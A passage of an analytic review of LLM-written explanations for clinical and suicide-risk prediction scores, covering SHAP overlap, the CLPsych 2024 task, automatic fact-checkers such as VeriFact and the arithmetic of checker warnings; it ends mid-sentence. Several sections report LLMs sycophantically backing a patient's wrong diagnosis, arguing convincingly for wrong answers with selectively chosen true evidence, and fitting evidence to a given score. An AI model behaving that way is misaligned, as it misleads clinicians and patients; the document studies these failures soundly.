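Zhu and colleagues' XGBoost model predicts death in intensive care. They compared an LLM's reasons for the score with a separate estimate of each input's influence on it, which they calculated using SHAP, a common feature attribution method.

SHAP assigns each input a share of the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction. It adds the inputs in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the prediction. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of death with no information about a patient, 20% given only her age, 25% given only her lactate (a blood marker of poor oxygen supply) and 50% given both. Age adds 10 percentage points if it comes first and 25 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 17.5. Lactate adds 15 or 30, so its value is 22.5. The two values add up to the 40 points between 10% and 50%.

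Zhu and colleagues took the three inputs with the largest SHAP values for each patient, $A$, and the factors in the LLM's explanation, $B$. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If the top three inputs are age, lactate and breathing rate, and the LLM cites age, blood pressure and creatinine, the lists share one of five distinct factors, so the overlap is 0.2. If they shared two factors, the overlap would be 2/4, or 0.5. An LLM that named all three top inputs and four others would score 3/7, or 0.43, so the measure penalises explanations that cite extra factors.

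The LLM was llama3.2:3b, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer. It wrote explanations from a single prompt in one set-up and took four steps in the other: interpreting the data, applying clinical guidelines, considering possible causes and writing the explanation. Both set-ups produced explanations for the same 38 patients, but only 14 explanations from each could be compared with SHAP.

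| Average over 14 patients (95% interval) | Single prompt | Four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the top three SHAP inputs | 0.171 (0.075–0.279) | 0.077 (0.018–0.143) |
| Explanation fits the predicted risk level | 92.9% (78.6–100%) | 78.6% (57.1–100%) |
| Guideline grounding | 0.143 (0.071–0.238) | 0.762 (0.571–0.929) |
| Plausibility | 0.671 (0.571–0.764) | 0.700 (0.557–0.843) |

Both overlaps are low, and they look worse when compared with chance. If an LLM picked three factors at random from 17 variables, about as many as the study lists, the expected overlap would be 0.11, and 46% of explanations would share at least one factor with SHAP, compared with the 50% observed with the single prompt. This comparison is rough because the LLM did not necessarily name three factors, but the results give little reason to think that either set-up identified what had moved the score.

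Guideline grounding is the only measure on which the two set-ups clearly differ. It measures the use of clinical guidelines, not whether the record supports the statement. Some of the improvement is expected, because one of the four steps is to apply guidelines. The explanations became more like textbook medicine but no closer to the predictor's reasons, and a reader would have trouble telling these two kinds of improvement apart. Agreement with the risk level is also unsurprising, because the prompts contained the predicted probability. The difference between 92.9% and 78.6% is two patients.

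SHAP is an imperfect reference. Urea nitrogen and creatinine are both markers of kidney function, and SHAP may divide the credit between them so that neither reaches the top three, even if kidney function matters most overall. If the LLM then cites kidney failure, whether that counts as a match depends on how the researchers link phrases to inputs. Zhu and colleagues used simple rules. Sampling is another source of error. The SHAP values for NEURON, a clinical system discussed below, varied slightly when the researchers recomputed them on resampled data.

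Zhu and colleagues also removed impossible values from the LLM's copy of the data but not from the predictor's. In the LLM's copy, lactate was missing for 81.5% of patients and temperature for 93.4%. XGBoost can learn from whether a value is missing. For example, if doctors order lactate tests mainly for patients they are worried about, a missing result could lower the predicted risk, but an LLM is unlikely to cite a test that nobody ordered. Deleting the values the LLM cites and recomputing the score would be a useful second check.

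### Giving the LLM the predictor's workings

Designers can avoid much of the guessing about what drove the score by putting the feature attributions in the prompt. In *DiagnoLLM* (2025), a neural network estimates the probability of Alzheimer's disease, and the LLM receives that probability with the five most influential inputs, their values, their attribution scores and the normal ranges. The LLM then writes its reasons and gives its own yes-or-no decision, which is not independent because the LLM has already seen the network's probability.

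A system for predicting patients' needs for pain relief after abdominal surgery restricts the LLM further. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support*, the LLM receives only the predicted probabilities and SHAP contributions, and is instructed not to add diagnoses or causal claims. This gives it much less material for constructing its own argument, but it also can't mention anything in the notes that the predictor did not use.

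LLM explanations can cover most of what SHAP identifies and still be readable. In *NEURON* (2026), the factors the LLM's narratives mentioned accounted for 94.2% of the total SHAP weight. The narratives scored 0.807 on criteria meant to reflect human judgement, compared with 0.558 for the SHAP output. The 94.2% isn't comparable with Zhu and colleagues' Jaccard index of 0.171, because a long narrative that mentions many factors improves coverage but lowers the Jaccard index.

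An LLM can also name the right factor but get its direction wrong, saying that it raised the prediction when it lowered it, or the reverse. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) compares LLM-written explanations with SHAP values on non-clinical data, including credit applications and students' exam results. Every LLM stated at least 90% of the input values correctly, but errors in direction were more common. One model, mistral-large-2512, got the direction right for 81% to 97% of factors, depending on the dataset.

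Many of these errors occurred where the predictor had learned something surprising. In the credit data, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour, though it sounds like a bad sign. This value and two similar ones caused 43% of the direction errors on that dataset. For some students, all three top factors pointed towards passing, and two of the LLMs wrongly presented favourable factors as risks. More expensive LLMs did better overall, and claude-sonnet-4-6 and gpt-4.1 correctly handled the cases that smaller models got wrong. If a hospital's predictor had learned that an alarming finding goes with lower risk, a small LLM might well report the opposite, and readers would find that more plausible than the correct explanation.

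Designers can catch such errors automatically. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that uses an LLM to extract each factor's rank, direction and value from a finished narrative and compares them with the SHAP table. The system sends any mismatches back to the LLM that wrote the narrative to correct. If there are none, it reports that the narrative is "100% faithful to the SHAP table". That wording is accurate, but readers could easily take it to cover claims that go beyond the table. If the narrative adds that a patient's lactate is high because of an infection, the comparison covers the lactate and its influence on the prediction but not the infection.

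### Evidence for suicide risk levels that experts had already assigned

*Overview of the CLPsych 2024 Shared Task* (Chim, Tsakalidis and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that tested how well LLMs can find evidence for a given risk level in people's own writing. Fifteen teams worked with posts by 125 users of a Reddit forum about suicide. Experts had already rated 13 of the users as low risk, 74 as moderate and 38 as severe. The teams received the posts and the risk levels, and had to find phrases that supported each user's level and summarise the evidence. To protect the users' privacy, the organisers did not allow teams to send posts to outside companies, so the teams ran open models themselves, mostly small ones.

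Two graduate students in clinical psychology marked the reference highlights, $E$, and wrote the reference summaries. To score a team's highlights, $H$, the organisers took each reference highlight and found the submitted one closest to it in meaning, using a similarity measure called BERTScore:

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E}\max_{h \in H} R_{\text{BERT}}(e,h)$$

For the summaries, another language model estimated the probability $c(g,s)$ that a submitted sentence $s$ contradicts a reference sentence $g$. With $S$ the submitted sentences and $G$ the reference sentences, the two scores are

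$$\text{Consistency} = 1 - \frac{1}{|S||G|}\sum_{s \in S}\sum_{g \in G} c(g,s), \qquad \text{Contradiction} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\max_{g \in G} c(g,s)$$

Suppose both summaries have ten sentences, and one submitted sentence flatly contradicts one reference sentence. Consistency is 0.99, because only one of the 100 pairs conflicts. Contradiction is 0.10, because it counts only the worst match for each sentence. Neither score penalises vagueness, because a summary that said only that the user was going through a hard time would contradict almost nothing.

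The table shows the team with the best recall, the team with the best consistency, and a third team that based its evidence on SHAP. Weighted recall is recall with a penalty for highlighting more text than the students did.

| Team | Source of the highlights | Recall | Weighted recall | Consistency | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SophiaADS | Classifiers, topped up by an LLM | 0.944 | 0.489 | 0.944 | 0.175 |
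| UZH_CLyp | An LLM given the post and the level | 0.910 | 0.742 | 0.979 | 0.064 |
| INF@UoS | Phrases that moved a risk classifier, found with SHAP | 0.850 | 0.630 | 0.934 | 0.165 |

*Integrating Supervised Extractive and Generative Language Models for Suicide Risk Evidence Summarization* (Tanaka and Fukazawa, 2024) describes how the team with the best recall chose its highlights without using the risk levels. The system selected sentences that sounded suicidal, then added the most negative ones until it reached about 300 words per user. Among the poorer matches were "I'm not about to commit suicide" and a sentence about a friend's attempt. The system would have highlighted the same text whether the experts had rated the user low or severe risk, so high recall shows that a system can find text about suicide, but not that it can tell what distinguishes one risk level from another.

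Tanaka and Fukazawa's summaries open by stating the assigned level. In *Psychological Assessments with Large Language Models*, Blanco-Cuaresma (2024) gave the LLM a first sentence containing the level and had it continue from there. The scoring did not reward an LLM for pointing out that the posts did not fit the assigned level.

INF@UoS, the only entry in the table whose highlights were chosen for their influence on a prediction, ranked 14th of 15 on recall. This is consistent with the phrases that most influence a classifier being different from those that people find convincing, but it is a single result, and the classifier may have been poor.

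Some of the errors resemble those in clinical snippets. In *A Dual-Prompting for Interpretable Mental Health Language Models*, Jeon, Yoo and colleagues (2024) describe a post in which someone recalled a suicide attempt and wished to repeat it. The LLM misread this as a wish to succeed in life and reported a lack of confidence about achievements. Another of their prompts produced the highlight "This subreddit is a fantastic place", which is in the post but is little evidence of suicide risk.

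Results were generally worse for users at lower risk. The main LLM in Blanco-Cuaresma's study had a contradiction score of 0.178 for low-risk users and 0.045 for high-risk users. Chim and colleagues suggest that signs of low risk are subtler and that the absence of risk factors is hard to describe. An LLM that tends to overstate risk would produce the same pattern. There were only 13 low-risk users, and the prompt's only worked example was a high-risk user, so the data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

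The competition could not show whether an LLM would notice a wrong risk level, because the level was fixed in advance. The students who marked the reference evidence also knew the level and looked for text that supported it, so their reasons were found afterwards too and may not match what the original experts relied on. Chim and colleagues state that the task does not support claims that the evidence explains a person's risk. They also left out the 36 users whom experts had judged to be at no risk. Those users would have been the most informative group for testing whether an LLM finds evidence of risk where there should be none.

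### Rules that make the score and the evidence agree

*Beyond Risk Prediction* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem: a system may show alarming evidence next to a low risk level. The paper's system sorts Reddit posts into four categories, which from lowest to highest risk are Indicator, Ideation, Behavior and Attempt. A separate classifier copies phrases from the post as evidence. If the predicted category is Indicator, a rule deletes all the evidence.

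The rule guarantees that the evidence agrees with the category, but it doesn't make either more likely to be right. In cross-validation on 1,635 posts, the system put 550 in the lowest category, and 37 of these belonged in a higher one. The rule would leave all 37 without evidence, so a reader would see a reassuring category and nothing to suggest a mistake. Hu and colleagues recognise this problem and chose a version of the risk model that makes slightly fewer such errors. An earlier version had also given the lowest category to a post that belonged under Attempt.

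The test of the evidence classifier could not fully show this drawback. Before training and testing the classifier, Hu and colleagues removed 23 Indicator posts in which annotators had marked evidence. Some of these annotations may have been mistakes, but the posts were also the clearest examples of people disagreeing with the rule. The evidence F1 score of 0.7605, which combines precision and recall, therefore comes from data that already followed the rule.

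A conflict between score and evidence can be useful because it suggests that one of them is wrong. If the evidence classifier finds a strong statement of suicidal intent in a post with the lowest score, the system could send the post to a human reviewer instead of deleting the statement. This would create more work, and some of the alarms would be false, but it would keep the information the reviewer needs to catch an error.

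The LLM systems described above have no explicit rule of this kind, but telling the LLM the score and asking for reasons can have much the same effect, since the LLM may leave out findings that don't fit the score.

### Giving the LLM a wrong score

Researchers could use a control to measure how informative an LLM's support for a score is. They would keep the patient's record the same, replace the real score with a deliberately wrong one, and count how often the LLM still finds evidence for it.

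Suppose an LLM writes convincing support for 96 of 100 high scores that the predictor gave, and for 90 of 100 high scores that the researchers invented for low-risk patients. Reading that support would barely help a doctor tell whether a score is real. If the doctor first thought a score was equally likely to be real or invented, the estimated chance that it is real should rise only from 50% to about 52%. If the LLM supported just 20 of the invented scores, it should rise to 83%.

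The prompt should let the LLM answer that the record contains little support for the score, because Ahsan and colleagues found that such an option greatly reduced invented evidence. Researchers should also test wrong scores that are too low, since false reassurance may be the more dangerous error. Clinicians would then need to check the snippets against the notes. If the snippets for wrong scores are invented, the LLM is hallucinating. If they are all grounded, the LLM is selecting true findings to fit the score, which checking the snippets against the notes would not reveal.

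If a system gives the LLM SHAP values, changing only the score would make the score conflict with those values. Researchers should also run a version with another patient's SHAP values, to test whether the LLM detects that they don't match the record. A group of doctors should do the same task for comparison, because a long record may contain real evidence for almost any score, and people can rationalise too.

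No published test of this kind appears to use a clinical risk score. The closest experiment is not medical. Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, told LLMs to argue for the second-best answer to each of 500 common-sense questions. People rated how convincing that answer was on a scale from 1 to 5, before and after reading the explanation. GPT-4's explanations raised the average rating by 0.57, from 2.96 to 3.53, while Claude's raised it by 0.06 and GPT-3.5's by 0.10. All three increases were statistically significant.

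The effect sizes are hard to interpret. Before any explanation, ratings ranged from 2.96 to 3.74 across the three LLMs, a bigger difference than any explanation made. The LLMs were also instructed to convince the audience and not to acknowledge that other options were possible, which is much stronger than a request to explain a score. The ratings of factual correctness are more relevant to risk displays. People rated GPT-4's explanations 4.68 out of 5, even though every one argued for a wrong answer. Another LLM judged that 79% of these explanations used evidence selectively. An argument for a wrong answer can therefore consist mostly of statements that readers accept as true.

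*The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) describes a related medical test in which a simulated patient insists on a wrong diagnosis while the clinical evidence stays fixed. Since the patient adds no clinical information, any shift towards that diagnosis counts as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The study varies how wrong the belief is and how the patient argues for it, and finds that the LLMs responded to the pushback rather than to the belief itself. A wrong-score test could similarly include both slightly wrong scores and absurd ones. If an LLM supports both equally readily, it is probably not using the record at all.

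*Reading the Mask* (2026), on breast MRI reports, changes the structured findings given to the LLM and tests whether its written rationale changes with them. *LExT* (2025) changes the explanation instead. An LLM rewrites the reasons for a drug dosage recommendation to support the opposite answer, and the researchers test whether the original LLM then reverses its recommendation. The paper counts a reversal as a success because the answer follows from the reasons. A reversal would be more worrying in a risk display, since it could also mean that the LLM accepts any reasons it is given.

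The CLPsych data would be a good place to start. Researchers with access could give an LLM the posts of the 36 no-risk users, label those users as severe risk, and count how many summaries contradict the label.

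## How well automatic checkers detect unsupported statements

The radiologists working with Ahsan and colleagues took about nine hours to review the snippets for 16 cases. No hospital could review every patient's snippets that way, so some designers add a checker, an automatic procedure that tests whether the record supports a snippet. The table lists the main kinds, from strictest to loosest.

| Method | What it tests | Errors it can miss |
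|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | Whether the quoted words occur in the note | Quotations that are outdated, negated by their context or irrelevant |
| Source links | Whether a sentence in the note resembles the snippet | Small differences that reverse the meaning, such as a missing "no" |
| Entailment models | Whether a passage implies the snippet | Errors that only show up in another part of the record |
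| LLM judges | Whether the relevant facts in the record, taken together, support the snippet | Reasonable guesses that the judge would also make |
| The LLM's own confidence | How probable the LLM found the words it wrote | Errors that the LLM makes confidently |

### Exact quotations and source links

Exact matching, which Li and colleagues use, is the simplest check. It needs no medical judgement and catches quotations that do not appear in the source, a problem with many of the LLMs' quotations in Shen's study.

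A quotation that passes an automatic check can still mislead. "Sepsis" is an exact quotation from "R/O sepsis", but the doctor was trying to rule sepsis out. "Bleeding colon lesion" may come from a note written before surgeons removed the lesion. An LLM accurately quoted "This subreddit is a fantastic place" as evidence of suicide risk, but the quotation was nearly useless for that purpose.

*A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) asks an LLM for the shortest passage that supports each fact, although quoting whole sentences would make negation easier to spot. To avoid near matches, its prompt instructs the LLM to reject a note that gives a different dose or drug, or a different procedure on the same day. These rules are sensible, but an LLM has to apply them, and a text search can confirm only that the quoted words appear in the note.

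Exact matching doesn't work on abstractive snippets because their wording is new. To help radiologists find source sentences, Ahsan's study used software that compared meanings. It used ClinicalBERT to turn the snippet and each sentence into lists of numbers representing their meanings, then highlighted sentences with a similarity of at least 0.9 (the maximum is 1). The highlighted sentences were usually relevant, but the software often missed the supporting text, so a missing highlight was weak evidence of a hallucination. Similarity scores also detect negation poorly, because "has pneumonia" and "has no pneumonia" share a subject and most of their words.

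### Entailment models

An entailment model predicts whether a passage implies a statement, contradicts it or does neither. This is closer to what a clinician does than measuring how similar the two texts are. "The patient used to have a bleeding colon lesion" closely resembles "The patient has a bleeding colon lesion" but does not imply it, and a good entailment model should detect the difference.

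Older entailment models often failed when there was no evidence either way. *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025) describes a model trained on medical claims from Twitter that had an F1 score of 0.82 for verifiable claims but only 0.27 for unverifiable ones. A hallucinated snippet often resembles an unverifiable claim, because the note doesn't mention the finding. The model was small by current standards and was never trained or tested on patient records, so its scores are weak evidence of how well today's checkers perform.

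Good test data are also hard to find. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) combines two datasets into a benchmark of 2,035 scientific claims. All 152 contradicted claims come from one dataset and all 1,025 claims without enough evidence come from the other, so a checker could score well partly by responding to differences in style between the datasets. A fair test for snippets would draw every kind of error from the same patients' notes.

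Using a much stronger LLM does not necessarily solve the problem. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to check claims from medical answers against retrieved sources. Depending on the retrieval method, its precision was 56% to 64% and its recall 19% to 26%. These figures presumably refer to detecting false claims, because about 98% of the claims in the full dataset are true, and a checker that accepted every claim would score far higher on true ones. If so, GPT-5.4 missed 74% to 81% of the false claims. The retrieved sources may explain many of the errors, because they were sometimes too broad or too narrow to settle the claim.

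### How VeriFact checks a statement

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) presents a checker for text about a patient and tests it on summaries of hospital stays. The checker's three steps all use open models that a hospital can run on its own computers.

First, the LLM Llama 3.1 70B splits the summary into atomic claims, which are sentences that each state one thing. "He was intubated for worsening septic shock and improved after a stent" becomes several claims, so a false part can be judged separately from the true ones. The LLM splits the patient's notes the same way, and the system stores the results as facts.

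Next, the system searches the stored facts for those most relevant to each claim. It looks for similar meanings and shared words, and another model then reorders the results. The best versions retrieved 50 facts from the patient's whole record.

Finally, the LLM compares the claim with these facts and gives one of three verdicts, with an explanation. *Supported* means that the record fully backs the claim. *Not Supported* covers contradictions and claims that are only partly right. *Not Addressed* means that the record does not mention what the claim describes. In one example, a summary stated that a patient was intubated because of worsening septic shock. The retrieved nursing notes recorded that he was intubated for a procedure, and VeriFact correctly returned *Not Supported*.

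Each step can fail. In one case, a summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and reported no sign of various conditions, including an infection around the eye. The LLM turned this into the nonsensical claim that the heart ultrasound showed no eye infection. Retrieval matters even more, because a true claim looks unsupported if the search misses the right line in the notes. One of the best versions agreed with clinicians on 88.8% of atomic claims when given 50 facts per claim, but on only 70.9% when given five.

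VeriFact's verdict can also depend on how the facts are presented. One claim was that a patient's confusion came from taking Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. A nurse had recorded the mix-up, but the doctors attributed the confusion to infection. VeriFact returned Not Supported when the facts were listed by relevance, but Supported when the same seven facts were listed chronologically with dates. On average, the order changed agreement by less than three percentage points, so such reversals may mostly affect borderline claims. Errors about cause like this one are easy to miss, though, because each individual fact is true.

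VeriFact also treats the record as correct, so a summary that repeats a wrong diagnosis from an old note can pass. Because VeriFact searches the whole record, it can also pass a snippet that cites the wrong note, as long as another note supports the finding.

### What 92.7% agreement means

To test VeriFact, Chung and colleagues collected 13,290 statements about 100 patients from MIMIC-III. The statements were atomic claims or whole sentences, taken from summaries written by the patients' doctors or by an LLM. Twenty-five clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling them. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority label became the reference. Two more clinicians resolved the 478 cases in which all three had chosen different labels.

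VeriFact agreed with the reference on up to 92.7% of statements, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. Chung and colleagues conclude that VeriFact may check text against a record better than the average clinician does, but the two figures come from different kinds of statement.

| LLM-written summaries | Agreement between clinicians | VeriFact's best agreement with the reference |
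|---|---|---|
| Atomic claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |

On atomic claims, VeriFact agrees with the clinicians' majority label about as much as clinicians agree with each other. This comparison favours VeriFact, because it is easier to agree with a majority than with one other person. Suppose clinicians each label 90% of statements correctly, make independent errors and choose between two labels. Any two of them would agree on 82% of statements, but an equally accurate fourth clinician would agree with the majority of three others on 88%.

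The bigger problem is that most LLM-written statements were true. The clinicians' agreement statistics imply that at least 91% of their labels for LLM-written atomic claims were Supported. A checker that always answered Supported would therefore have agreed with them about as often as VeriFact did.

A checker for snippets needs to be good at finding unsupported claims, which clinicians themselves had trouble agreeing on. For LLM-written atomic claims that at least one clinician had marked Not Supported, pairs of clinicians agreed only 34.0% of the time. The figure is low partly because selecting claims with a negative label selects for disagreement. When one of three clinicians dissents, only one of the three pairs agrees, or 33%. Still, 34.0% is so close to 33% that unanimous verdicts of Not Supported must have been rare. Across the whole dataset, the three clinicians chose three different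 labels for 14% of the statements that at least one of them had marked Not Supported. If the same was true of the LLM-written atomic claims, all three agreed on Not Supported for only about 8% of them.

Chung and colleagues report that VeriFact recognises Supported statements well but distinguishes poorly between the two negative verdicts, choosing Not Supported too often and Not Addressed too rarely. Merging these two verdicts raised its best agreement on LLM-written atomic claims only slightly, to 89.3%.

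Their tables give this agreement in two forms, and together these limit how good VeriFact can have been at finding unsupported claims. The second form is Gwet's AC1, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\text{AC1} = \frac{p_a - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = 2\pi(1-\pi)$$

Here $p_a$ is the raw agreement, and $\pi$ is the share of claims marked Supported, averaged over VeriFact and the reference. With a raw agreement of 89.3% and an AC1 of 0.88, $\pi$ must be about 92% or more, allowing for rounding. So VeriFact and the reference rejected at most 8% of the claims on average, or 16% combined. They disagreed on 10.7% of claims, and each disagreement includes one rejection. That leaves at most 5.4 of the 16 percentage points for claims that both rejected.

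VeriFact and the clinicians therefore shared at most about a third of their rejections. If they rejected equally many claims, VeriFact found about a third of the unsupported ones, and about two-thirds of its flags were wrong. This estimate is rough because it uses rounded numbers, but VeriFact looks much weaker by it than by the 92.7% figure. Some of VeriFact's apparent errors may be the clinicians' errors, given how much the clinicians disagreed with each other.

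A later checker performed similarly poorly on the same dataset. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) reports a precision of about 0.29 and a recall of about 0.18 for its confident "Not Supported" verdicts. About 8% of the claims were unsupported, so a flagged claim was between three and four times as likely as a random one to be unsupported, but the checker missed more than four-fifths of the unsupported claims. The paper uses these verdicts to select training examples and counts only the most confident ones, which lowers recall. The figures come from only eight patients, and the researchers used the same patients' data to tune the system.

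### Other LLM judges

Some LLM judges agree with experts much better, but on easier or different questions. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, clinicians list the key facts that a summary should contain, and several LLMs vote on whether each one is there. The vote agreed with a panel of seven physicians more closely (kappa 0.81) than a single expert did (0.67). This method detects omissions, which VeriFact does not. But finding a listed fact in a short summary is easier than searching a long record for support, and the vote does not test whether the summary contains anything invented.

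Other judges grade the summary as a whole. The review *Artificial Authority* describes a judge based on o3-mini that scored summaries of patient records on nine qualities, such as accuracy and organisation. Its scores agreed well with clinicians' (an intraclass correlation of 0.818, where 1 is perfect), and it took 22 seconds per summary, while clinicians took about ten minutes. Such a judge could help a hospital choose between two systems, but it would be less useful to a doctor who wants to know which of four snippets is false.

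How researchers establish the correct labels can also affect a checker's measured accuracy. In *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation*, a checker labels each statement in a summary Supported or Not Supported, and a clinician then reviews the labels. This is quicker than labelling from scratch, but a clinician who has seen the checker's answer may be more inclined to accept it. For VeriFact, clinicians labelled statements without seeing its verdicts.

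Ahsan and colleagues designed a judge specifically for snippets. An LLM lists the conditions that a snippet mentions, checks whether the note contains each one, and assesses whether each is a risk factor for, or a sign of, the suspected disease. For "Recent fossa surgery and now on anticoagulants", it would check the note for the surgery and for the anticoagulants, and assess whether each makes a brain bleed more likely. This usefully separates grounding from relevance. However, reducing a snippet to a list of conditions could discard the words that make it false. For example, if the judge checks only for "colon lesion", it will find a match in the note about a lesion the patient used to have.

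The judge's ratings correlated with the radiologists', and Ahsan and colleagues used it to evaluate many more snippets than the radiologists could. But a correlation across all ratings doesn't show that the judge detects hallucinations. The radiologists found roughly 17 hallucinated snippets from FLAN-T5 and 7 from Mistral-Instruct. For Mistral-Instruct, detecting one more or one fewer would change the judge's measured detection rate by 14 percentage points.

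### The LLM's own confidence

A system can also use the probabilities that the LLM computed while it was writing the snippet. An LLM assigns a probability to each word or part of a word, given everything before it. Multiplying these probabilities would penalise long snippets, so researchers normalise for length, usually by taking the geometric mean:

$$\text{normalised likelihood} = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t\right)^{1/n}$$

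If a snippet has three words with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, its normalised likelihood is 0.87. If the middle word's probability were 0.1, the normalised likelihood would be 0.43. A low value suggests that the LLM spread probability over several continuations, which may happen more often when the note doesn't determine what comes next.

Ahsan and colleagues found that this confidence score separated grounded from hallucinated snippets with an AUC above 0.9 for both LLMs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They suggest that filtering by confidence may be enough to limit hallucinations. This filtering takes little extra computation because the LLM has already produced the probabilities.

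That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The result rests on the same two dozen or so hallucinations, from two LLMs that are now old. A low likelihood can also reflect unusual wording, so a filter might discard a true but rare finding. Some errors also come with high confidence, such as the false "history of sepsis" in the study by McInerney and colleagues, which was among the snippets ranked highest by the LLM's confidence. The LLM probably gave "sepsis" a high likelihood because the word was in the note, but it ignored the "R/O".

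### A verification step before the score

Most of these tests run the checker on finished text. A system that computes the score from LLM-written evidence could instead check that evidence first, to keep false evidence out of the risk model. *R-GCRED* (Saidi and Almulla, 2026) describes such a system for estimating the risk of depression from interviews and Reddit posts. GPT-4.1 extracts evidence of symptoms, each with a quotation of up to 25 words, and a separate model computes the risk from that evidence.

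Between these steps, the system accepts a piece of evidence only if it meets four conditions:

- The symptom is one of those that the system had retrieved as possibly relevant to the passage.
- The output has the right format.
- The quotation can be traced to the passage.
- The quotation supports the claimed symptom.

The last condition is the most valuable because it could catch an accurate quotation that doesn't support the claim. It is also the hardest to automate, and the paper does not specify which model or rule checks it.

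The paper reports that verification reduces the share of unsupported evidence from 7.6% to 1.9%, but it is doubtful that anyone measured this reduction. The table's title calls it an "expected" robustness analysis. Two other table titles also begin with "Expected", while the titles of the main results tables do not. The paper does not report how many items the comparison covered or who judged them, yet its discussion still presents the reduction as a finding.

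The numbers are also slightly odd. Verification accepts 92.4% of the evidence and rejects 7.6%, exactly the share that was unsupported at the start, yet 1.9% is still unsupported afterward. This means verification must have accepted about a quarter of the unsupported items and rejected about the same number of supported ones. That could happen by chance, but without counts the drop to 1.9% is best read as a projection.

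The paper has better evidence about the extraction step. Three mental health experts, one of them an author, rated how well the source text supported 120 pieces of evidence, including deliberately difficult cases. The average rating was 4.20 out of 5. This suggests that GPT-4.1 usually extracted real evidence, but it doesn't show how much the verification step added.

### What a checker does to a list of snippets

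A checker's sensitivity is the share of false snippets it flags, and its specificity is the share of true snippets it passes. Suppose a checker with 80% sensitivity and 93% specificity examines 1,000 snippets, of which 5% are false.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False snippets | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| True snippets | about 67 | about 883 | 950 |
| Total | about 107 | about 893 | 1,000 |

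Most of the flags are wrong, even though the checker is right about more than nine snippets in ten. This happens because there are 19 times as many true snippets as false ones, so a small error rate among the true ones produces more flags. With $p$ as the share of snippets that are false, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{p \times \text{sensitivity}}{p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p)(1-\text{specificity})}$$

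If 5% of the snippets are false, 38% of the checker's warnings are correct. If a better LLM wrote the snippets and only 1% were false, that share would fall to 10%. Improving the LLM therefore makes the checker's warnings less reliable, and clinicians could learn to ignore them.

The checker in this example is still useful. Only 1.1% of the snippets it passes are false, compared with 5% of the full list, and a person who reviewed only the flagged snippets would find 40 of the 50 errors while reading about a tenth of the list. A confidence filter with an AUC of 0.9 would produce about 160 false alarms instead of 67 to catch the same 40 errors, assuming the likelihoods of true and false snippets follow bell curves of equal width. The checker tested on VeriFact's dataset would help much less. Among 1,000 claims with 80 unsupported ones, it would flag about 50 and find 14 of the 80. Of the claims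 it passed, 6.9% would still be unsupported, compared with 8% of the full set.

Deleting everything the checker flags is riskier than asking someone to review it. In the example, automatic deletion would remove 67 true snippets along with the 40 false ones. In a system like that of McInerney and colleagues, each deletion also changes the average from which the model computes the risk. A patient with a real fever could get a lower score because the checker missed the line in the notes that recorded it.

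### Why the errors that pass may be the most convincing

The ten false snippets that the checker misses, out of 1,000 snippets in total, are unlikely to be a random sample of the original 50 false ones. Suppose that 25 of the 50 are obviously wrong and the checker catches 95% of them, while the other 25 are plausible and it catches 65%. Its overall sensitivity is 80%, but about nine of the ten it misses are plausible.

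A claim that a feeding tube could come out "into the brain" is easy to reject, but many doctors would infer a history of heart failure from a patient's bypass surgery. An LLM judge may well make the same inference and accept it as support, because it has learned from much the same medical text as the LLM that wrote the snippet. In VeriFact's tests, the same LLM wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged those claims. Using a different LLM as the judge might reduce shared errors, but LLMs trained on similar text would probably still share some.

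*Quality, readability, and information fidelity*, a comparison of consent documents written by LLMs and physicians, describes the same danger. It identifies the main risk as medically plausible inferences stated as established facts about the patient, more than claims that contradict medical knowledge. Consent documents differ from risk displays, but an LLM writing a snippet to support a risk score is prone to the same kind of inference, because it is asked to find evidence for a particular disease.

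None of the tests described here shows how a checker's sensitivity varies with the plausibility of the false statements. This would be straightforward to measure. Clinicians could rate how convincing each false statement is before they see the checker's result, and researchers could then compare detection rates for more and less convincing statements. VeriFact's dataset would suit this because its labels are public and several clinicians have already read each statement.

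### Grounded snippets that had no effect on the score

Even a perfect checker could establish only that the record supports a snippet. In *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns*, evaluators compared each item in an LLM's explanation of a risk prediction with the patient's record. If the explanation cited a heart rate of 120, they looked for that value in the vital signs. If it mentioned homelessness, they checked that someone had documented it and that the LLM had not inferred it from other details. A check this thorough gives strong evidence that the heart rate was 120 but no evidence that it raised the predicted risk, because that depends on the model and is not recorded in the chart.

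Mrs Hale, the invented patient with a 40% risk of pneumonia, had four snippets. A perfect checker would pass "Wears hearing aids", which is true and had no effect on her score, and flag "Transferred from Ward 7", which is false but raised her risk from 0.31 to 0.40. If the display then hid the flagged snippet without recomputing the score, her doctor would see only true statements, but the score would still depend on the false one.

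## Whether clinicians notice wrong evidence and act on it

A false snippet that gets past a checker can mislead a clinician only if the clinician reads it, believes it and does not check it against the notes. It then has to change a judgement, such as how likely pneumonia is or which test to order. The probability that a displayed false snippet changes a judgement is the product of the probabilities of these steps, each taken among the snippets that got through the step before:

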